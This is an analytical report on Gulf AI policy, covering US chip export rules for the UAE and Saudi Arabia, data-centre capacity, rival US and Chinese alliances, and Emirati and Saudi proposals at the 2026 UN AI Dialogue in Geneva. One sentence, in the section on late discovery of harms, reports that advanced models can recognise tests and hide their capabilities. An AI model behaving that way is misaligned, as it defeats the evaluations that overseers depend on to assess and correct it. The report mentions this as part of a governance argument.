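The official reasons for the upgrade were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also mentions the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion of US technology and its renewed promise to match domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Neither the announcement nor the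 rule gives Emirati AI ethics or safety policy as a reason. The reputation that Al Olama and other officials had built at AI summits may have helped in private, but there is no public sign that it helped the UAE get chips.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the terms, pointing to concerns about diversion to China and to a 49 per cent stake that the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had bought in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Freifeld adds that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Leber and colleagues thought it unclear what the United States had gained from the change.

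Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 and backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and xAI among Humain's partners. Humain also has an Arabic language model, Allam, and sells AI products to consumers and businesses. Saudi Arabia is outside the export category that the UAE joined in July, so Humain has no equivalent of G42's exemption and its plans still depend on American approval.

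### How much capacity is running

Gulf announcements often give the planned size of a project, which can be many times larger than the part under construction. An export licence allows a company to receive chips, but the company may not yet have bought them, installed them or found the electricity to run them.

Work began in 2025 on Stargate UAE, the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt (GW) first phase of the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power*, a press release from 17 November 2026, still described them as due that year, and there was no confirmation by early December that they were running.

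Humain's overall target is more than 6 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic-language report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The projects under construction or out to tender are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that construction had begun on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. In October, Humain was still seeking a contractor for another 100 MW in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Their combined 200 MW is about 3 per cent of the target.

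| Project | Announced size | Chips | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | No licence needed for approved recipients; the rule gives no quantities | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Aleria, Abu Dhabi | Not stated | 16,000 from Nvidia | Reported as deployed, August 2026 |
| Humain, all sites | Over 6 GW | About 27,000 planned with Nvidia | First installations planned for late 2026 |
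| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | Not stated | First 100 MW under construction |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Not stated | Out to tender |
| Hexagon, Saudi government | 480 MW | Not stated | Unclear whether running |

The 27,000 GPUs come from an expansion of Humain's partnership with Nvidia in October 2026. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the number of chips and the power, which works out at about 3 kilowatts per GPU. This ratio allows a rough comparison with the other projects, though chip generations differ. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 GPUs, and the full 5 GW about 1.6 million. The 16,000 chips in CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) would need about 50 MW. Aleria's expansion also includes a data centre in the United States,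 so some of its chips may not be in Abu Dhabi.

Another reason for caution about the Hexagon figure is that its 480 MW may not be equivalent to 480 MW of AI chips. Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom’s rise in global AI governance bodies* describes Hexagon as the world's largest government data facility, and such a centre may mainly store records and run public services.

Shortages of money and electricity could slow Saudi data-centre construction even if Washington approves every chip shipment. In November 2026 Humain signed financing deals worth up to $667 million with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026). According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, up to $293 million would pay for GPUs drawing about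 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, forty times as much capacity. Nexithon takes this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.

Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the UAE campus, at full size, could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. At the Geneva meeting, Guterres urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, a target that would be hard to meet at a site this large.

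In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that by September Emirati officials were considering spreading its later phases across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings, according to The Straits Times. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Alexander (2026) remained optimistic about the region as a whole in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. The evidence on Qatar's data-centre plans is too thin to compare them with the Emirati and Saudi figures.

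### A small share of world computing power

The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. That leaves 10 per cent for the other 191 UN members, an average of about 0.05 per cent each.

The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's target would together exceed 11 GW. That is nearly a fifth of the world's data centre capacity in May 2025, which Goldman Sachs estimated at about 59 GW, according to the television station KVIA. The estimate covers data centres of every kind. Other countries are building too, so the Gulf's eventual share would be smaller even if both projects reached full size.

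A country's share of the hardware is also a poor guide to who can use it. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed US customer. If that capacity goes to Saudi sites, the kingdom will host more computing power, but an American company will use about 60 per cent of the addition. Governments wanted capacity-building from the Dialogue. For that, a ministry in a poorer country would need affordable access to Gulf machines, which building them does not guarantee.

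### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two leading AI powers were also recruiting partners. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica with a non-binding declaration. The US-led initiative aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues name the ten, none of which is a Gulf state. Any Gulf signatory must be among the 14 earlier ones, which they do not list.

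Membership could make it easier to import chips. The State Department plans a platform that would verify the origin of chips and AI equipment and speed them through customs. It will begin with a pilot in Panama and may extend to other members. A trusted record of each shipment would help a Gulf state whose imports depend on convincing Washington that chips will not be diverted to China.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more formal body. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended. It has a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its first priority is capacity-building. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 member countries, including eight that joined after the ceremony. Oman is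 the only Gulf state among them.

Oman's Foreign Ministry's *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) presents membership as part of the same policy as taking part in the UN Dialogue. Ali Al Shidhani, the communications official who signed for Oman, expected membership to bring access to research, technology and other members' experience of AI governance. He also said it would let Oman help shape international rules. An organisation that promises training and technology has an obvious appeal for a small state without the budget of the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

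A country can take part in both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Oman's signature on the WAICO agreement therefore does not show that it has chosen China over the United States, nor would a Gulf state's signature on the Pax Silica declaration show that it has chosen the United States over China.

### Hedging, alignment or business

Some analysts explain these choices as hedging, in which a state keeps ties with both Washington and Beijing so that neither can cut it off. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) traces the Gulf's Chinese partnerships partly to American reluctance to share the best technology, and proposes that Europe and the Gulf cooperate to resist pressure from both powers. Lawfare describes Gulf ties to the United States as "ambivalent" and reports concern in Washington about placing so much computing power in the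 Gulf.

Gulf governments have good reason to hedge. One US administration blocked their chips, the next released them, and a third could block them again. Oman's membership of WAICO and China's reported bid to join the Riyadh-based DCO fit this explanation best, though the DCO's August list of candidates did not include China.

The second view is that the largest Gulf investors have sided with the United States. The UAE's promises to reduce AI ties with China and invest in the United States support this view, as does the pressure on G42 to become an American company. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the relationship in 2025 as more of a bargain. It wrote that the Gulf took Trump's chip policy as a sign of a more "accommodating and transactional" environment, and expected easier rules for Gulf sovereign funds investing in the United States. The Cairo Review's *Great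 Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow* questions whether rivalry with China still drives American policy in the region. If it does not, Gulf states may be exchanging investment and military support for chips without having permanently chosen a side.

The third explanation is that Gulf states have energy and capital and want to sell computing power and AI services abroad, including in Africa and Asia. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. Al Olama's call in Geneva to spread AI infrastructure more widely would suit such a business, and so would Saudi Arabia's offer there to link East and West.

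So far there is little evidence of these customers. The one large outside buyer in Humain's October announcement is American, and the chairman of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has spoken of serving the UAE's own agencies and companies. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warned that Humain could struggle to secure customers as it sought outside capital. Signed contracts with governments or companies in Africa and Asia would make the commercial explanation much stronger, but data centres and training programmes that Gulf states fund would not, because they could equally be aid or diplomacy.

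For hardware, the evidence favours alignment in the UAE's case. A company that wants Nvidia's best chips cannot treat Chinese firms as ordinary customers or partners, whatever its government would prefer. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions by requiring data centres that use American chips to check whether customers have direct or indirect owners in countries under a US arms embargo (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Arab News, 2026) adds that the measure targets Chinese companies' remote use of overseas data centres. The rule also introduced new licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all outside the Gulf.

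These controls make it hard for Gulf states to hedge between the United States and China in computing power, but leave them largely free to do so in diplomacy. Oman can sign a Chinese agreement, and Saudi Arabia can invite both powers to a conference, without installing a Chinese chip. Statements in Geneva about openness to all sides are therefore weak evidence of how a Gulf state will build its data centres.

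The published terms also don't allow outsiders to check whether the UAE has kept its promise on China. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Gulf deals still needed formal governance and oversight mechanisms. A better test will come when G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, shortly before the second Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May. If the company has become American by then, it will have given up some independence in exchange for its chips. If Washington renews the exemption even though G42 has not become American, the UAE will have shown that it can bargain.

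## What the United Arab Emirates said in Geneva

On 6 July 2026, four days before the United States eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE, Al Olama told the Dialogue that AI could become tyrannical and that giving more people access to it was one way to prevent this. Three days later the state news agency, WAM, published a very different account, in which the minister listed Emirati achievements and urged other countries to shift their attention from regulation to results. The UN's record of the plenary session where he gave the warning contains nothing about results.

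### The speech

The fullest record is the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening day. Ministers had three minutes each, and the organisers had set the microphones to switch off after that.

Al Olama began with the UAE's own record. It manages 80 ports around the world, appointed the first AI minister and has an AI "diffusion" rate of 70 per cent, a measure of how widely people use the technology. The minister then turned to AI agents, systems that can act and take decisions without waiting for instructions. People earn the name of tyrant or merciful ruler through their decisions, the argument ran, so machines that take decisions can earn it too. Al Olama named three historical protections against tyranny and applied each to AI:

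- separation of powers, which he took to mean that the many should have access to AI as well as the few
- decentralisation, which he gave as the reason for Emirati investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America
- an independent judiciary, so that "institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI" and act as its custodians

The analogy is loose because separation of powers normally stops the people who make decisions from also judging them, and access to a chatbot gives its users no check on the company that runs it. Building data centres in Africa spreads the hardware, but control stays in the UAE if an Emirati company owns them.

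The remark about a judiciary is the boldest of the three. An international court for AI would need a treaty, jurisdiction over governments or companies, and a way to enforce its rulings. Al Olama proposed none of these. In June, the UAE had endorsed the Arab Group's request that states keep the sovereign right to set their own AI policies, and a court would limit that right. The remark is probably best read as general support for the UN. Al Olama did not mention the rights of women, children and people with disabilities in the speech, though the UAE Mission to the UN had listed them among its priorities for the Dialogue.

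### Two published accounts

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, followed the speech closely but left out the UAE's own investments abroad. The minister, Al Olama, had described what the UAE was doing, but the newspaper reported a demand on everyone that infrastructure "must be spread throughout the world". It also reported that an independent judiciary "must be formed", which is firmer than his words. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* went further, reporting that he called for "independent judicial mechanisms" to oversee AI across borders.

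WAM's account, carried in Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026), has almost nothing in common with the transcript.

| Point | United Nations transcript | The National | WAM, in Aletihad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as a possible tyrant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access for the many | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emirati investment in Africa and South America | Yes | No | No |
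| Independent judiciary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agentic AI in 50% of government operations | No | No | Yes |
| AI system for drafting law | No | No | Yes |
| Shift from regulation to outcomes | No | No | Yes |

WAM attributes the last three points to the minister's "address". Al Olama may have made them at another session, or they may come from a longer written statement, since the UN invited delegations to email their texts for publication. WAM's report also describes the Scientific Panel as "expected to present" its first findings at the Dialogue, although the Panel had presented them three days earlier, so at least part of the report probably predates the meeting. The outcomes proposal still counts as the UAE government's published position, but there is no evidence that the plenary heard it.

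### Governing outcomes

In WAM's English version, Al Olama called for a shift "from regulation to governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to "integrated ecosystems" of governments, critical sectors and society. The Arabic version in Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, refers more narrowly to a shift away from regulating *technology*. The English could mean fewer rules, while the Arabic leaves room for strict rules about what AI does to people.

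Neither version gives measures, limits or institutions. To work in practice, a system of this kind would need at least five steps:

1. The government decides which results matter, such as wrong decisions or unequal treatment, and sets limits for them.
2. An organisation puts the AI system into use.
3. The organisation or an outside body collects data on what happens to the people affected.
4. A regulator or auditor compares the data with the limits.
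5. If the results are bad, the regulator orders a correction, compensation or withdrawal.

Rules that apply before release require a developer to test an AI system and document its risks before anyone relies on it, and may also require an independent assessor's approval. Secretary-General Guterres asked for a rule like this the same morning. Under the proposed child safety pledge, no company should deploy an AI system that children can access unless it has undergone child-specific testing and is subject to independent oversight. He compared this to how societies already treat medicines and toys.

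### An example: deciding benefit claims

Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month. For 9,000 of them, the documents are in the country's main language, and the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent. The other 1,000 rely on translated documents, and the system wrongly refuses 12 per cent of those. That makes 210 wrongful refusals a month (90 plus 120), or 2.1 per cent of all claims.

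Under rules that apply before release, an assessor runs the system on old claims whose correct answers are known. If the test includes several hundred translated claims, the 12 per cent error rate should be obvious, and the assessor can block the launch before anyone loses money. If it includes only 20, the assessor should expect two or three wrongful refusals and could easily dismiss them as chance.

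Under outcome-based governance, the system launches and the evidence comes from appeals. If appeals take three months, the system will have wrongly refused 630 people by the time the first results arrive. Even then, it may meet a 3 per cent limit set for all claims, because the average is only 2.1 per cent. The ministry would need a separate limit for translated claims to see the problem. People who never appeal would not appear in the data.

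| | Rules before release | Outcome-based governance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results, data sources, plans for human review | Wrongful refusals, delays, differences between groups |
| Timing | Before the first real claim, and again after major changes | During use, as appeals and audits produce data |
| Who can stop the system | An assessor or regulator, by withholding approval | The ministry, a regulator or a court, if the law gives it that power |
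| Main weakness | Test cases may not resemble real claims | Claimants have to suffer the harm that supplies the evidence |

The most important gap in the Emirati proposal is that it does not specify who can stop the system. If only the ministry can, the body that chose the system also decides whether it has failed.

A government can both test a system before launch and monitor it afterwards. The argument for testing first is strong for benefit claims, because the ministry already has thousands of old cases to test with and a family that loses its income may not be able to wait for an appeal.

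### Late discovery and ageing rules

The main objection to waiting for outcomes is that some harms come to light too late. A ministry that later pays a refused benefit cannot reverse an eviction that followed the refusal. Ressa, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, said in Geneva that she had warned about social media's effects for more than a decade "until the damage was done and it was too late to act". The next day, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, similarly argued that safety and security "cannot be added at the end", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

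Supporters of the outcomes approach can reply that fixed rules age quickly. One panellist, who works with AI companies, told the Dialogue that governance rules could be outdated by the time governments finalise them. She also gave a practical reason to look beyond individual models, which is that a large American healthcare system uses large language models, small ones, in-house tools and other firms' products, so assessing any one of them would miss how they work together. This is a good argument for the "ecosystems" half of WAM's account, but it has little bearing on when the assessment should take place.

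The Scientific Panel's presentation raised problems for both approaches. Bengio reported that advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them and hide their capabilities, which weakens any test before release. Song Haitao, speaking for the Panel's working group on governance, said that researchers "can hardly measure the real impact of governance", whether for a business or a country. This is a problem for a policy that relies on measured outcomes.

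A government loses little by launching first and correcting later if any harm would be visible within weeks and someone could repair it, but it needs proof before launching if the harm would be hidden or permanent. The published Emirati proposal does not distinguish between these kinds of harm.

### How the EU and US positions compare

Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU and its member states. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU has adopted uniform, risk-based rules that intervene only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable", with the aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A system that decides benefit claims would be an obvious candidate for such rules, unlike a spam filter.

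The EU's written statement is tougher than Viola's speech. In it, the EU warns of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technology whatever the consequences, a warning that is not in the transcript of the speech. But the EU also told the Dialogue that it promotes an "AI-first approach", so it shares the UAE's enthusiasm for adoption. It argues that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

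Katie Strickland, the US representative, argued that companies, unlike government, understand the state and direction of AI development, so voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to keep up. She also wanted governments to adopt AI themselves and set an example. Her position was milder than that of the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

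In WAM's account, the UAE's position is fairly close to that of the United States. Both want governments to adopt AI early and worry that rules will fall behind the technology. The UAE would move away from the American position only if it enforced limits on outcomes, because companies could then no longer treat compliance as voluntary. In the UN transcript, the speech is closer to Europe's position, since it gives UN institutions a guiding role that the United States rejects. Nothing indicates that the Emirati government intended the difference, but the UAE can point each audience to a version it will like.

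### AI agents in half of government

The first policy WAM reports Al Olama citing is the plan for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. An agent handling a trade licence renewal could check the applicant's records, request a missing document and issue the licence, whereas a chatbot might just explain how to renew it.

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced the plan in April 2026. Half of government "sectors, services, and operations" are to run on agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that can act without human intervention. The plan aims to lower costs, raise productivity and speed up services. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026)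 says the target covers the federal government.

WAM describes the UAE as the first country to make such a commitment. Portugal's minister told the same plenary about a similar plan for an "Agentic State" that would use AI in licensing, procurement and healthcare, but gave no percentage or deadline.

The Emirati percentage is hard to interpret because officials have applied it at different times to sectors, services, operations, procedures and tasks. If small tasks count as much as large ones, ministries could reach 50 per cent by automating routine paperwork and leaving tax penalties and benefit claims to people. That would be safer but much less transformative than the April announcement implies.

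By early December the government had taken these steps:

- **May 2026:** It launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* presents them mainly as help for staff.
- **August:** More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that began the project's work on strategy and policy, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).
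- **September:** Sheikh Mohammed introduced an AI adviser for the Cabinet, as Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*.
- **25 November:** The Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a platform called FedAI, which gives government bodies shared access to AI models and tools.
- **27 November:** The government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join FedAI. It also enlisted nine technology companies to help train more than 80,000 employees, according to Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

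Mira, an assistant that people will use to access government services, is due in March 2027. The UAE has delivered some working tools and much of the organisation around them, but it has not published what share of operations agents now handle.

The published safeguards are general. The April plan is for a phased rollout based on "continuous performance and impact assessment", and at the same meeting the Cabinet approved a policy on secure data sharing. At the August workshop, Huda Al Hashimi summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", which is hard to reconcile with the talk in April of action without human intervention. The April and May announcements include no limits on errors, no route for appeals and no list of decisions that only a person may take.

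The plan also falls short of the standard that WAM says Al Olama recommended to the world. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the targets from November, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half, placing at least 90 per cent of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, and improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 per cent. Only the last is about whether decisions are right, and it has no baseline or definition, so it could mean reducing errors from 10 per cent of cases to 1 per cent, or something else.

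Incentives may be a bigger problem than definitions. For two years the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI. In the benefits example, suspending a faulty system would hurt the assessment of the minister best placed to do it. Mira adds to this concern because the Cabinet has approved it as the "unified and exclusive" platform for government services, according to Sky News Arabia. If no other route remains, people whom the assistant misunderstands may have to complain through it.

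### AI for drafting law

The other policy in WAM's account, the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, is older. The Cabinet approved it in April 2025, together with a Regulatory Intelligence Office to design and run it. The system is meant to work in this order:

1. It gathers federal and local laws, court rulings, government procedures and public services into one database.
2. It follows legal developments in other countries as they happen.
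3. It looks for gaps in Emirati law.
4. It suggests updates, which officials can then draft and assess with the help of AI.

Dubai Eye 103.8 described the database and its monitoring functions, and the Dubai Media Office said the target was to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

The system could make outcome-based governance more practical. If the ministry in the benefits example discovered its error after three months, it could change the rules within weeks. But faster changes would also burden everyone who has to follow the law. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Dubai, expected the rules for businesses to change more often, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*.

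In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretariat presented a white paper on the system at Davos, written with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a G42 company (UAE Government, 2026). The main published safeguard is that AI acts as an assistant and human judgement remains the final authority, as Nandkeolyar reported in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. That is clearer than anything in the plan for AI agents, though a person who approves hundreds of machine-written amendments may not examine each one closely. Presight's role raises a separate question, because a company in the country's largest AI group has helped plan how the state will write its laws, which may include laws governing AI companies.

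Pinsent Masons still described the project as a vision after the Davos presentation. The new office and the white paper exist, but there is no public evidence yet that the system has helped draft a law or measurably saved time.

### The meeting with Guterres

Al Olama also met Guterres on the sidelines of the Dialogue. According to WAM, whose English and Arabic reports are the only detailed accounts of the meeting, the minister reaffirmed the UAE's support for the UN's efforts to build a global framework for cooperation on AI, and spoke of using AI for development and a better quality of life. Neither version mentions money, compute or any other specific commitment.

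Guterres had given the UAE an obvious opportunity when he called for a global AI fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had nominated institutions to his capacity-building network. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network on 7 July, named Saudi Arabia among the participants but not the UAE. The list in the transcript has fewer than 20 names, so it may be incomplete.

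Al Olama's remark in the plenary about investing in Africa and South America came closest to an offer. He named no country, project or sum, and did not say whether governments there would get computing power free, at a discount or at the market price. The UAE may have discussed something more definite in private or submitted it to the UN's Partnerships Hub. In public, it supported the Secretary-General but did not respond to his request for money.

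## What Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states said in Geneva

Saudi Arabia spoke shortly before the UAE in the plenary on 6 July, and both focused mainly on access to AI. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, presented access as something the world owes to everyone, while the UAE's Al Olama presented wider access as a protection against tyranny. The Saudi press reported that Alswaha wanted access to AI to become a human right. Qatar announced a new coalition, and Bahrain announced a possible treaty. There is much less to report about Oman and Kuwait.

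### The Saudi delegation

The delegation that MCIT announced included Alswaha, SDAIA's president Alghamdi and Abdulmohsen bin Khothaila, the Saudi ambassador to the UN in Geneva. It also included representatives of the Saudi Human Rights Commission and people from a state centre for cultural communication. Haytham Alohali, head of the telecoms regulator, also took part.

The Human Rights Commission is a state body, and the ministry did not explain what the Commission's representatives would do in Geneva. They would have been useful advisers to a minister proposing a new human right, but the Saudi accounts of Alswaha's speech and meetings list nobody from the Commission among the senior officials who attended.

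### Alswaha's argument

There are two main accounts of the speech. The United Nations transcript appears to give an interpreter's English version, and it gets the minister's surname wrong. The Saudi newspaper Okaz published a longer summary in Arabic and English. Together they give this argument:

1. Two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and intellectual property.
2. Most of the UN's more than 190 member states could therefore miss the AI revolution, and preventing this is a shared responsibility.
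3. Saudi Arabia can link West with East and North with South through its location, reliable digital infrastructure and leading role in energy.
4. As the centre of the Arab and Islamic world, it will develop language models that represent more of the world's people.
5. The world should move from treating internet access as a human right to making AI access one.

The third and fourth steps appear only in Okaz, and the fifth has different wording in the transcript.

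Alswaha's claim about concentration is sound. The Scientific Panel's figures for large supercomputers also put the combined share of the United States and China at 90 per cent. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* the next day, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. That gives the two leading countries 88 per cent, though model counts are only a rough guide to who owns intellectual property.

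Saudi Arabia's offer to link regions is harder to assess. Alswaha said the kingdom would reach 6 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, while the world would need more than 80. The Saudi share would be less than 7.5 per cent of that need, and only a small part of Humain's planned capacity is under construction. Even if fully built, Saudi data centres would help other countries only if those countries could afford to use them.

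Other governments made similar offers. Kazakhstan promoted a fibre-optic route between Europe and Asia and plans for at least 1 gigawatt of AI data centres. According to the United Nations transcript of the second day, Thailand's minister offered the country as a "trusted convener" and a place to test AI rules. Saudi Arabia has more energy to offer than either, but its dependence on American chips weakens any claim to stand between the major powers.

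If the language promise leads to better Arabic models, they could reduce harm as well as represent Arab culture. Bogantes Zamora said models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data. But most Muslims do not speak Arabic as their first language. Indonesia's minister asked for help with AI in local languages, and the Pakistani campaigner Nighat Dad said automated content moderation fails in Urdu and Bengali. Okaz does not report which languages besides Arabic Saudi Arabia will cover, by when, or whether outsiders will be free to adapt the models. Portugal was more specific in the same plenary, naming Amália, an open model it had launched for European Portuguese.

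### A necessity or a human right

In the UN transcript, Alswaha urges the meeting to declare AI an "existential necessity" for people, the planet and prosperity. He says the UN declared the internet an "essential necessity" ten years earlier and that the world then failed collectively. Okaz instead uses "human right" for both the internet and AI. The interpreter may have softened the Arabic, or Okaz may have worked from a prepared text that Alswaha changed as he spoke.

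The wording matters because a right gives a person a claim and someone else a duty to meet it. A government can agree that AI is necessary without taking on any such duty.

The comparison with the internet is also weaker than it sounds. Alswaha was probably referring to a 2016 UN Human Rights Council resolution, which condemned governments for deliberately disrupting internet access but did not create a separate right to be connected.

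### What the right would require

Human rights lawyers commonly say that states must respect, protect and fulfil a right. For access to AI, this would mean that a government must:

- not take access away without good legal grounds, for example by blocking a chatbot or shutting down the internet during protests
- stop companies from denying access unfairly, for example by refusing customers because of their ethnicity
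- provide access where the market does not, as far as it can afford, including electricity, internet connections, training and models in local languages

The duty to provide would be by far the most expensive. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*, El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said his government had distributed more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to students, but some in mountainous areas could not connect and played solitaire instead. Bogantes Zamora said 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. A right to AI would oblige governments to connect them first, which Alswaha said the world had failed to do.

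Companies would have narrower duties than states. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, they should find and address harm to people's rights, but they don't have to supply their products to everyone. A duty to serve poor or remote customers would normally have to come from national law, as it does for telephone services in many countries.

The right also would not help Saudi Arabia get American chips, because people hold human rights mainly against their own government. Alswaha argues from inequality between countries to a right for individuals, but the first does not lead directly to the second. China's minister instead said that all countries have an equal right to develop and benefit from AI, as did Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building. A government could enjoy that right while its citizens gained nothing. A human right would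 demand more of the Saudi government, because people in Saudi Arabia could invoke it against the state.

### Support in UN texts

The best existing basis is the right to share in the benefits of science. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets it out in Article 27, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does so in Article 15. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, told the Dialogue that every person and community has the right to take part in science, including AI, and to benefit from it.

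South Korea's ambassador went further, calling access to AI "a basic right to be enjoyed", according to the United Nations transcript of the human rights discussion. He cited Human Rights Council resolution 59/11, which South Korea helped to bring about, and said it highlights everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of new digital technologies. Mexico's representative also spoke of technology as a right in itself. Other states therefore expressed ideas similar to Alswaha's, though they did not present them as a Saudi proposal.

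These texts support a general right to benefit from technology, which falls short of a specific right to AI. The Declaration and the Council's resolutions are not treaties. The Covenant is, but it binds only the states that have joined it, and Saudi Arabia had not joined as of 2025. It is also unclear whether sufficient access would mean a free chatbot, the best commercial model or the computing power to build one. Saudi Arabia would need to specify this in a draft resolution, and neither account of the speech mentions a draft.

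Articles 27 and 15 also protect authors. Universal Music Group's representative cited them in the same discussion to argue that artists must control how AI developers use their work. A right to AI based on these articles would therefore have to accommodate people who want to keep their work out of AI.

### Access and protection

A right of access to AI does not protect people from having AI used against them. A government could give every resident a free AI assistant and still use AI to identify protesters. Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital rights group Access Now warned that AI was already "supercharging" the surveillance of protesters and journalists, and argued that people need agency even more than access.

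The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked for a right to remedy, because people often cannot challenge decisions made with AI. Elizabeth Tan of the UN refugee agency gave the example of an asylum seeker. If an AI tool mistranslates an interview or gets an identity check wrong, the person may lose access to the asylum procedure without knowing how the decision was made or how to contest it, and more access to AI would not solve that problem.

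The two aims can also conflict. Indonesia delays children's access to high-risk online platforms until age 16, and its minister said platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. A universal right to AI would need exceptions for rules like Indonesia's.

A state can pursue both aims. South Korea's new AI law requires operators of high-impact systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. In the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, described a simpler safeguard that lets citizens see who has looked at their personal data, including doctors and police, and ask why. Neither account of Alswaha's speech mentions surveillance, appeals or limits on what the state may do with AI. He had only three minutes, but a promise that people could challenge AI decisions would have made the proposed right more convincing.

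### The Saudi meetings and the capacity network

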